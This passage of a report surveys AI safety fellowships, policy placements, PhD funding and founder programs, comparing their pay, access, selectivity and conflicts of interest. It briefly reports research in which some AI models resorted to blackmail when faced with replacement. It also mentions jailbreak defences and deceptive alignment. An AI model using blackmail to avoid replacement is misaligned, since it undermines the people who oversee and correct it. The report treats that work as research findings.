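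Improving Claude's abilities is capabilities work, and Anthropic calls some of these projects "capabilities-focused". Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows directly. In its earlier call, Anthropic said the program aimed to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", but in the later one it referred to "AI research and engineering talent".

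The separate tracks partly meet the critic's request, because applicants can now see that a project may be about capabilities. But Anthropic used one application portal for its autumn 2026 round and by default considered candidates for all five tracks. It said it was working on separate applications for later rounds. Applicants who want to do only safety research can say so when Anthropic asks for track preferences, and can check the project before accepting a place.

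### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's program is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, about a month longer than Anthropic's. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring from OpenAI researchers, and can work at Constellation or remotely. OpenAI (2026) expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The program's priorities include safety evaluation, privacy, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse. Fellows get credits for OpenAI's API but no access to its internal systems.

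OpenAI announced its safety fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team that October and a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

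The journalists had also asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers working on existential safety, meaning protection against threats to humanity's survival. A company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing."

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims. In its announcement, OpenAI said the fellowship was meant to support independent safety research and develop new talent. OpenAI had already set the dates, arranged office space and prepared an application form, so it can't have invented the program that morning in response to the article. But it knew the journalists were asking about safety and could have timed the announcement with the article in mind.

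OpenAI's fellowship probably can't do what the disbanded teams were supposed to do, which matters more than its timing. An in-house team can examine a model before release and argue for a delay, while fellows without internal access can study only what OpenAI makes available to them. They may still produce good research, but OpenAI would need its own staff, or outsiders with much more access, to do the rest of the teams' work.

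### Placements for senior researchers, other experts and students

The Anthropic Residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, such as professors, company founders and senior engineers. They don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that as AI models improve, researchers increasingly need to be good at setting a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have these skills already. Each resident has a mentor and time for self-study.

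A placement lasts six weeks, three months or six months, and pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Anthropic prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices, where they use its frontier models on problems outlined by its researchers. Applications for the current round closed on 22 November 2026.

A separate fellowship, announced in Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for specialists in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. From 12 January to 8 May 2027, fellows will test and improve Claude's reasoning on questions that have no single checkable answer. The pay is $100,000 to $167,000. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, and a legal scholar might build a dataset on AI law. This work could help people use AI to think through safety problems, but it would also make Claude a better product.

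Google DeepMind hires students as interns and through Google's Student Researcher program. These are general research positions rather than safety fellowships, so a student who wants to work on safety has to find a place on a safety team. Microsoft and Meta also hire research interns. Interns can often use the company's internal code and tools, but they have to follow its rules on confidentiality and publication.

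### Topics, publication, access and hiring

The table compares the fellowships and the Residency.

| Program | Who sets the topic | Expected result | Access | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Mentors pitch projects; fellows choose and shape them | Public output, such as a paper | Mainly public models and tools | 25–50% of earlier cohorts received offers |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Fellows work with mentors within OpenAI's priorities | Paper, benchmark or dataset | API credits; no internal systems | No results yet |
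| Anthropic Residency | Anthropic researchers outline the problems | Readiness for full-time AI research | Frontier models | At Anthropic or elsewhere |
| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Project matched to the fellow's background | Tests and training environments for Claude | Frontier models and internal evaluation tools | No results yet |

Fellows in Anthropic's main program have some choice of project, but they choose from ideas that the company's researchers already like. MATS fellows in an Anthropic stream are in much the same position. But MATS also has mentors from other organizations, so an applicant who dislikes one company's priorities can apply to a different stream.

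Fellows seem to get wider access when their work is more useful to the company. The Conceptual Reasoning fellows get internal tools and will work on improving Claude, while OpenAI's safety fellows have no internal access. Companies have sensible reasons to protect unreleased models and user data, but some important safety questions, such as whether a company's internal monitoring works, can't be answered without access to them.

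Publication policies are harder to compare. In their calls for applications, Anthropic and OpenAI say what they hope fellows will produce, but not what happens if a fellow finds something the company would rather keep private. Applicants should ask who makes the final decision on publication and whether the company can delay a paper, especially if they will need the paper to get their next job.

Anthropic's main program also works as a hiring trial, although the company does not guarantee anyone an offer. The researcher who advertised it in August 2025 said that it and MATS were probably Anthropic's main sources of recruits for safety roles. Fellows can judge the company too, but those who want an offer have good reason not to criticize it or turn down a project.

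### Choosing a company fellowship over an independent one

Astra offers technical fellows about as much compute as Anthropic does, so compute is not much of a reason to choose a company fellowship. Access to well-known mentors is not a strong reason either, since Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who are possible mentors for Anthropic's Residency, have both mentored at MATS. Anthropic's higher pay could matter more to an engineer who has a family and lives in an expensive city.

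The best argument for a company fellowship is that the results are more likely to be used. Mentors know which problems the company is struggling with and can take a promising method to the people who need it. One fellow found a way to use only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic says this became a key component of the safeguards on its more dangerous models.

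A fellowship's ties to a company also affect which questions fellows study. The company is likely to propose projects that make its models safer to sell, and less likely to propose research on whether it should stop building them. Companies do support some work that is uncomfortable for them. For example, fellows at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices and found that some resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. But that research was about the models' behavior, and a fellow who wanted to investigate the companies themselves would be better off at an independent organization.

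A safety fellowship can also improve a company's reputation without changing how it develops AI. Publishing the results reduces this concern because outsiders can judge the research. Companies would reduce it further by publishing how many fellows in each cohort worked on safety and which teams later hired them. People who mainly want to work at Anthropic have good reason to apply to its program. Those who want to keep their options open may prefer MATS or Astra, where they can still work with a company's researchers while meeting other employers.

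## Governance fellowships and European summer programs

Technical fellows usually finish with a paper about an experiment that other researchers can rerun. Policy fellows may finish with a report or short memo, or may spend a year as temporary staff in a government office and leave with no work under their name. Policy fellows need to be right about AI, but their proposals also need someone with the legal power to act on them and a reason to do it now.

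GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research on how the US Department of Labor could better measure AI's effects on jobs, a task the government gave it in the AI Action Plan. To write something useful on this, a researcher has to know the department's instructions and what data it could realistically collect. Sometimes this knowledge of institutions is a fellow's main qualification. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from a program in Cambridge, England, lists a project by Christina Krawec on which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection tools could work for AI. Krawec had worked at the agency.

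Policy researchers also get slower feedback than technical researchers, whose experiments can fail within days. A law may take years to pass, and nobody can repeat the vote to test whether a better memo would have changed the result. Beginners therefore depend heavily on people who have seen proposals succeed and fail.

### The GovAI fellowship

GovAI started at Yale in 2016 and is now an independent think tank. It runs three-month fellowships twice a year in both London and Washington. A GovAI report lists 81 fellows for 2025, more than double the year before, although the director's introduction to the report gives 74. GovAI expected to host about 100 in 2026.

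Each fellow on the research track has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with the supervisor's help, which leaves ten weeks for research and writing.

GovAI fellows can write a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post, and research managers help them decide which would be most useful. The format can matter as much as the topic. A journal article helps someone who wants an academic job, but the policy debate it was meant to inform may be over before peer review is finished. Fellows also attend weekly seminars, question experts and comment on each other's drafts.

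Calvin Duff, a fellow in the London round of January to April 2026, had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. Few AI researchers could have read the material. Such a study could help British or American officials learn whether arguments familiar to them mean anything to a Chinese audience. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 36 fellows from the London round, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) lists 16.

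The Washington version focuses on how the US political system shapes AI policy, and GovAI recruits people with different political views for it. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* offers $21,000, but only to people who already have the right to work in the US. London fellows get £12,000, or £1,000 a week, which is a little less than LASR offers technical researchers there, and GovAI can sponsor a temporary visa. GovAI also pays towards travel to both cities and provides weekday lunches, but does not list housing as a benefit.

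People who already work in Washington policy can sometimes do the fellowship part-time. For those who don't have time for that, GovAI runs a free 12-week course that takes five hours a week and meets after working hours.

### GovAI's applied track

In summer 2026, GovAI added an applied track in London for people who don't want research to be their main job. It had noticed a shortage of operations and communications staff, program managers and people who can work with policymakers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to choose their own projects, but in practice organizations such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience submitted projects. GovAI now describes the track as one where it or its partners propose the projects.

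That change makes sense because a researcher can study a question alone, but a communications specialist needs an organization whose work they can communicate. Going by the examples of past projects in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, one fellow might plan a series of events, and another might work out how an AI safety organization should present itself to the public. A partner that uses the result can also tell a future employer how well the fellow did.

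GovAI recommends the research track to people who want to explain research to policymakers, because its researchers do this themselves. But past applied projects include memos for live policy debates, so the tracks overlap somewhat.

### Horizon and other routes into policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its 2027 call, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes the process.

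Horizon fellows train part-time and online from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analyzing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May, they apply to the offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whom to take. Nearly everyone finds a place, and most start in the summer.

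Once the placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow and the host supervises the work. Fellows with less than about three years of experience can join only think tanks, for six months. More experienced fellows get 12 months and may be able to renew. For 2027, Horizon added a senior level for people with about 12 years of experience who could lead a team's work or advise top officials.

Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster program for experienced people. According to Opportunity Desk, a listings site, it places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. It suits a security engineer who already knows how government works, whereas the ordinary fellowship is for people who still have to learn that.

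The donor adviser Founders Pledge interviewed some of Horizon's early fellows, and its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that all of them felt the program had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. That is encouraging, but people are likely to speak well of a program that has just given them a salary and a good placement. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

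The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank whose fellowship is closer to GovAI's than to Horizon's. Fellows work full-time for three months on their own policy projects with a mentor, in Washington or remotely, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). The 2026 cohort had 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The cohort included a second-year undergraduate, a Marine Corps pilot and a former assistant director-general of UNESCO.

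| Program | Who chooses the work | Length and place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI research fellowship | Fellow, with a supervisor's advice | 3 months in London or Washington | £12,000 or $21,000 |
| GovAI applied track | GovAI or a partner pitches projects | 3 months in London | £12,000 |
| IAPS | Fellow, with a mentor | 3 months in Washington or remote | Fully funded |
| Horizon | Host office | 6 or 12 months in Washington, sometimes renewable | Salary of $78,000 to over $190,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits |

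In Europe, the Talos Network runs a fellowship in EU AI policy. One former fellow, Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, proposed ways to keep monitoring AI models' reasoning if it shifts from text that developers and regulators can read to internal numbers. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, she then went to Cambridge to test how well frontier models keep secrets.

The Tarbell Fellowship is for journalists who cover AI. Reporters need some of the same skills as policy staff, such as judging a company's claims about its own model and explaining them to people without a technical background. Larkin lists 22 November 2026 as the deadline for the 2027–28 round.

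### The dispute over outside-funded staff

Horizon's critics object to a private organization paying people who help write public policy. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) summarized a Politico investigation of fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to lead work on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had another, who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared the fellows' network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

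Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another foundation run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows working in Congress or the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The article focused on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, has hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of such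 chips.

This shows that a fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill, but not that one did. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked. Many people who worry about China's military also want chip controls, so Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without the fellow.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued more broadly that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

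Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves host offices to direct the fellows' work. A person close to the organization told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays arguing against heavy regulation of AI. Horizon also says it accepts no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, another listings site. If that is true, Stretton was wrong to describe the fellows as industry staff, though foundations can have policy goals too.

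Horizon's reply is convincing about day-to-day control, since a senator can ignore a fellow's advice, but less so about which subjects get attention. Donors choose to give Congress extra help with AI and biotechnology instead of, say, housing. Whoever prepares a busy senator's briefing also affects which risks the senator hears about, even if they try to be fair. And the influence can outlast the fellowship, because more than 90% of Horizon's alumni go on to full-time jobs in policy and government, which Horizon regards as a success.

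Stretton's rule would solve the problem by keeping AI fellows away from AI policy, but that would leave the program with little purpose. If Congress applied the rule consistently, it would also affect many other sponsors. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) includes energy and environment fellowships from ClearPath and the Climate Solutions Foundation. Requiring each office to publish who pays its fellows and which bills they work on would be more practical, and voters and journalists could then judge for themselves.

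Congress could also hire its own experts. In October 2026, no one on a House member's personal staff appeared to work only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Most staff who handle AI also cover several other subjects and rely on committee staff for technical knowledge. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, planned to hire what looked like the first specialist.

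Some people want to go further and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's in-house think tank until 1995. The journalist Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, urged lawmakers to rebuild it. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reported on a new bill to do so in November. Publicly paid staff would avoid the conflict of interest that worries Stretton, but earlier attempts to revive the office have failed. Until Congress pays for more expertise, a member who refuses an outside fellow may have no AI specialist.

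### ERA, Pivotal and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Several European programs grew out of research centers and student groups concerned about human extinction. They tend to put technical and policy researchers in the same cohort because many of their founders cared more about preventing a particular catastrophe than about using any one method.

Seven of ERA's 24 fellows in summer 2026 worked in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in AI governance. The technical governance fellows used technical work to answer policy questions. For example, Joshua Obayomi asked whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train a model across many separate sites. Governments that hope to monitor AI by watching large data centers need to know this, because distributed training would be harder to spot.

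The other groups' projects had less in common. Anna Upreti, who had helped build a language model in India, studied how an AI system's beliefs about oversight affect its behavior. Darryl Slabe, who had worked in criminal prosecution, studied when companies should be criminally liable for developing or releasing dangerous AI. The categories are loose, however, and technical governance included a project on British labor policy.

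In a mixed cohort, a lawyer who wants to require a safety test can ask an engineer whether the test is possible, and the engineer may learn that the regulator has no power to demand it. But a seminar that everyone can follow will be too basic for some participants, and ten weeks is little time to both learn a second field and finish a project. ERA probably suits people who are still deciding between technical and policy work better than those who have already chosen.

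ERA used to take fellows only in summer but now takes them at other times of year too. *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Girish Gupta, a technical researcher with a background in theoretical physics who had spent a decade as an investigative journalist. Another cohort starts in January 2027. ERA accepts people at any career stage and covers visas and research expenses on top of the stipend.

Pivotal grew out of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative and also supports governance research. Nicole Wong studied Chinese AI governance and catastrophic risk as a Pivotal fellow before helping to run GovAI's fellowships, according to her GovAI staff page, *Nicole Wong*.

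The Center on Long-Term Risk, which has also run a summer research fellowship, focuses more narrowly on preventing AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale, which could happen even if humanity survives. One possible cause is conflict in which powerful AI systems threaten each other and carry out their threats. Research on this can involve game theory, philosophy, and experiments with AI models, so it doesn't fit neatly into either a technical or a policy track.

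## Doctoral funding, residencies and founder programs

Even a MATS fellow who gets both extensions leaves after about 15 months. That is long enough to finish a paper, but not to learn to lead research or to work through many of the field's problems. People who need years can do a doctorate, take a salaried residency or start an organization.

### Funding for a doctorate

Doctoral students paid from a professor's grant may have to work on that professor's project, so bringing their own funding gives them more choice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has funded students through the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows get tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. They can choose any topic that fits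 the institute's definition of existential safety, which covers preventing extinction and other permanent disasters. Research that only aims to prevent self-driving car crashes or make AI models more competent in general does not qualify.

The institute lists 15 fellows, eight from the class of 2022 and two from 2025. Zhijing Jin, from the 2022 class, is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Three others from that class co-wrote a paper about the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. These are good results, but students who can get into Berkeley or MIT might have done well with other funding.

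Fellows also agree to give half their gross pay, including stock, to charity if they join a company that is racing to build AGI and not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The rule applies to jobs taken within two years of the fellowship, even on a safety team, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest. But a student who signs at the start of a five-year degree is making a promise about a job they might take seven years later, when the companies and the law could be very different.

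The Future of Life Institute took no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the program, and it has not said when it will reopen applications. The pause also affects its US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship, which offered the same stipend.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, once had a dedicated fellowship for doctoral students. In April 2022, it recommended about $1.84 million over five years for 11 students, or roughly $33,000 per student per year including tuition. Students can now apply to a broader program, described in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. The program funds degrees, sabbaticals and months of independent study, and is open to applicants from any country. The foundation tries to decide within six weeks. It prefers applicants who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts their topic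 or requires them to teach. Recipients must report any other income, and the foundation may then change the grant.

Cecil Abungu, who had focused on constitutional law, used one grant to spend a year studying AI governance and a second for a doctorate at Cambridge. He said that without the second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a computational biology startup, used a grant to move into AI safety and guessed that the move would otherwise have taken several months longer. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to profile, so these are probably some of its better cases, but a small grant could plausibly save someone a few months.

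The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students who study how AI systems cooperate or come into conflict. It picked 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open until 20 December 2026 and offers budgets for compute, conferences and wellbeing.

### Is a PhD too slow?

Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is a good way to become a research lead, someone who can come up with a research agenda for others to follow. Testing an idea can take six months, and an experienced supervisor can often tell at the start that it will fail. Gleave's case depends on how soon AI transforms the world. A new student would have about five years to lead research after graduating if that takes ten years, but almost no time if it takes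 five.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in November 2024 for people finishing programs such as MATS and ARENA, says that applying takes between a few days and a few weeks, with fees of around $80 per university. Someone who applies in December has until the following September to decide whether to go, and can leave later if something better comes up. It argues that, compared with living on short research grants, a doctorate offers steadier money and an adviser, with about as much freedom.

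*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. It argues that most academic papers never influence anyone who builds AI, partly because academics don't know which problems companies are facing. Students may wait months to learn whether a project worked, they often work alone, and many are unhappy. They also lack the compute and model access that companies have. The author later called compute a medium-sized problem, since academics can often show that an idea works on a small model.

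Rapid progress in AI makes some thesis topics much riskier than others. A thesis about the quirks of one model could be out of date before the student finishes. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants about this, and about theory with assumptions so restrictive that it is little help in understanding real systems. A student could work on a question that will still matter when the models change, such as how to check a model's work when a person can't follow it.

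AI could also overtake the students. A reader of Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) guessed that about half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability. Another reader replied that newcomers will use AI to improve their work and don't need five years of experience to contribute. Even if the second reader is right, five years of training before doing anything useful is hard to justify, and students who do useful research from the first year risk much less.

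One argument for doing a PhD is that it may add a researcher to AI safety. A safety organization that loses one candidate will usually hire another person who cares about safety, but a university might give the place to someone with no interest in it. A PhD is therefore a good choice for people without a job offer, as long as they have a supportive supervisor and are willing to leave the program. It is a weaker choice for someone with a safety job offer.

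### The MATS Residency

The lowest salary in the MATS Residency is almost four times the Buterin stipend. MATS also sets no fixed limit on compute, provides visa support and pays up to $25,000 towards relocation. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in its offices in London, Berkeley or Washington.

MATS's *One program, three ways to contribute* describes the three tracks residents can choose from: Bridge, Anchor and Incubation. Bridge lasts 6 to 24 months and is for experienced people who want a safety job afterwards, such as a physicist changing fields or a MATS alumnus waiting for a visa. Those new to AI safety start with a week of orientation, then spend three weeks reworking an earlier project around a specific threat from AI. Staff introduce residents to employers and can write referral letters. People who have never done research are better suited to other programs.

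Anchor offers one to two years as a staff researcher to people who don't want a PhD or postdoctoral job. Residents write a research agenda in their first four weeks, and outside reviewers help assess their work after a year. The track is shorter than most doctorates, though MATS calls it a "long-term home". It also doesn't lead to a degree, so someone who hopes to become a professor will still need a doctorate.

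Every 12 weeks or so, residents submit evidence of their progress and goals for the next period. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, advisers sit on the panel that reviews this evidence and may recommend whether support should continue, although MATS calls them "a resource, not a line of oversight". This system leaves residents free from day to day and should catch projects that are making little progress. It could also push people towards work that looks good after 12 weeks, although MATS says it wants them to take risks and expects some projects to fall short.

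The Residency has no results yet, because MATS plans to make its first final offers in late December 2026. The application form, described in MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, includes a question about what applicants would do without a place. If MATS later compares those answers with what rejected applicants actually did, it will have much better evidence of the Residency's counterfactual effect than it would get from a survey of satisfied residents.

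### Visiting places and shared offices

Researchers who already have a salary may only need somewhere to work near other people in the field. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* brings people who work full-time on AI safety to Berkeley for three to six months, with a new group each quarter. It covers travel, housing and meals but normally pays no stipend. Visitors continue their own projects and have no compulsory activities, but Constellation expects them in the office at least three days a week. They can stay for up to six months in any two-year period.

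The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity whose main project is a shared office. Its founding team opened the office in September 2023 for small organizations, training programs and individual researchers. The membership types LISA lists include visiting members and whole organizations. A new organization there gets a desk and neighbors who understand its work, and can meet possible recruits from ARENA over lunch.

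### How Apollo Research started

Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, first read about AI risk in 2015, when someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work and began a doctorate. In 2022 he started doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He told Bergal that the grant settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that knowing someone would bet on him was encouraging.

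Hobbhahn paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. He came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. At MATS he had time to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find Apollo's first staff. His mentor, Evan Hubinger, encouraged him to start the organization, and AI safety donors provided the initial money. By 2026, Bergal was listing Apollo among the field's larger employers, and Hobbhahn had become a MATS mentor.

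Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", a line MATS uses in its advertising. The claim is more convincing than most testimonials because he can point to the agenda and the people he found at MATS. But Apollo also depended on the years of training and the research grant he had beforehand, and on donors afterwards. Someone else might have started a similar organization once AI companies needed these tests, perhaps a year or two later.

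### Programs for founders

MATS hopes its Incubation track will make successes like Apollo easier to repeat. Applicants say what they will do in the first 90 days and what evidence would make them stop. Teams planning sensitive research also explain how they will decide what to publish. After about 12 weeks, two founders of safety organizations and someone with funding or evaluation experience assess the team's progress. For people who want a shorter trial, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a fellowship track whose mentors include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact.

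BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* offers a much quicker test. Participants bring a friend or possible co-founder to San Francisco for five days, with expenses covered and up to $200,000 in grants available. *Announcing Incubator Week v2* describes an earlier version at LISA. Participants developed their ideas on Tuesday and Wednesday, calling experts by the end of Tuesday, then wrote a pitch on Thursday and asked BlueDot for money on Friday. Five days is enough to find out whether two people work well together, but probably not whether their research will work. Hobbhahn, for example, spent months on experiments before he had a plan.

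Catalyze Impact accepts people who don't yet have a co-founder or even an idea. Eleven organizations took part in its London pilot in the winter of 2024–25, and Catalyze Impact said several had already received initial funding from its network of donors and investors. Entrepreneur First's def/acc program supports defensive technology, on the theory that protective technology is often the best answer to dangerous technology. The table lists other options, drawn from the online directory *Founder Toolkit* and the programs themselves.

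| Program | Intended for | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Individuals or teams, with or without an idea | Co-founder matching, mentoring, help with seed funding and time working together in person |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Possible co-founders | Five days in San Francisco and up to $200,000 in grants |
| Constellation Incubator | People without an idea, and new organizations | Office space, help with operations and contacts |
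| Seldon Lab | Companies that have not yet raised seed money | 12 weeks in San Francisco |
| 5050 | Scientists and engineers | 12–14 weeks of help building a startup |
| MATS Incubation | Founders of organizations or research agendas | Salary and support for 6–24 months |

A better measure of an incubator's success than the number of organizations that pass through it would be how many are still operating after two or three years, and whether anyone uses their work. Starting an organization is much easier than keeping it useful. Failures are also instructive, and *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, includes Ronak Mehta's May 2026 postmortem of Coordinal.

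### Does the field need generalists more than researchers?

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), Kairos and Constellation argued that generalists, meaning people who can run programs, recruit staff, manage projects, make grants or start organizations, had become harder to find than researchers. They estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programs for other roles would train around 300. Aspiring program managers have few ways to prove their ability and no equivalent of the established series of programs that aspiring researchers can move through.

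The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because they are roughly in proportion to the number of people doing each kind of work. Kairos and Constellation also say that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research. The fellowships train 300 people for non-research work and 2,000 or more for research.

Their evidence from hiring is better. They spoke to about 30 senior people and heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who meet the main requirements.

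Employers want generalists to know the field and be strongly committed to its goals, which could be criticized as asking too much. Kairos and Constellation accept that an accountant or lawyer doesn't need this background, but argue that a program manager does, because someone without it would miss good opportunities. Their argument seems right for choosing which research to fund, but less so for running a conference. A capable manager could also learn a lot about the field in a few months on the job.

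Research fellowships might also produce generalists. Kairos and Constellation say this is rare, but there are important exceptions. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent an organizer a document on how to improve the program, and later ran it. Hobbhahn went from research to running Apollo. A fellowship could help more people become generalists by letting them manage a project or organize an event alongside their research.

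Kairos and Constellation think each additional researcher now adds less, especially outside the top 10%, and that AI may automate research sooner than most other work. But they say they aren't making a strong claim about whether generalists or researchers have more impact. Both organizations run training programs, so they stand to gain if donors agree, though they also know the hiring problems firsthand.

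Bergal, who funds this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, thinks many recent hires at places such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting or joining organizations that bring in new people. A person who recruits one equally able colleague for life roughly doubles their own contribution. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that those who could do this should seriously consider it, but didn't know how many could. The gain also depends on the recruits eventually doing something useful themselves, so a field can't keep moving its best researchers into recruitment.

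Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage with the Generator Residency, planned for 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents were to spend the first few weeks developing project ideas and meeting people at Constellation, then run a project with their own budget. Suggested projects included a conference, a travel fund for students and a hiring system shared by several small organizations. Selected residents could continue for another three months. The organizers hoped to place most residents looking for work in full-time jobs within a year, so they can't fully judge the first round until August 2027.

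By November 2026, the residency had led to at least two new programs, according to Larkin. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Both are for people who already have useful skills, so they could help fill vacancies faster than training more beginners would.

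## How applicants are selected

MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants in its summer 2026 round, within the 4–7% range it gives in its advice to applicants. Several other programs are about as selective.

| Program | Applications | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 5.3% or 6.1% |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
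| Anthropic Fellows | Not published | Not published | About 1.6%, by an estimate Larkin cites |
| BlueDot Impact courses | Not published | Not published | Under 50% |

ARENA reports that it made 30 offers, but also that it selected 35 people. Eight of the 35 could not come, which leaves the 27 who started, so 35 is probably the total and 30 may be the first batch of offers.

People apply to several programs, so their chance of getting into at least one is higher than these rates suggest. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes getting into MATS for autumn 2026 after Astra and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship had rejected them. They applied to nine MATS streams and got into one, run by OpenAI's safety team.

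People applied for ARENA's eighth round between 24 February and 8 March 2026, took a coding test over the following weeks and had interviews in early April. They got decisions on 15 April, about six weeks before the program began. ARENA looks for technical ability, especially in Python, and for people who are likely to work on AI safety instead of general AI development. It can test technical ability, but it has to judge what people are likely to work on mostly from what they say about their plans. Because ARENA advertises in narrow channels, most applicants already know something about the field.

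### The MATS summer 2026 round

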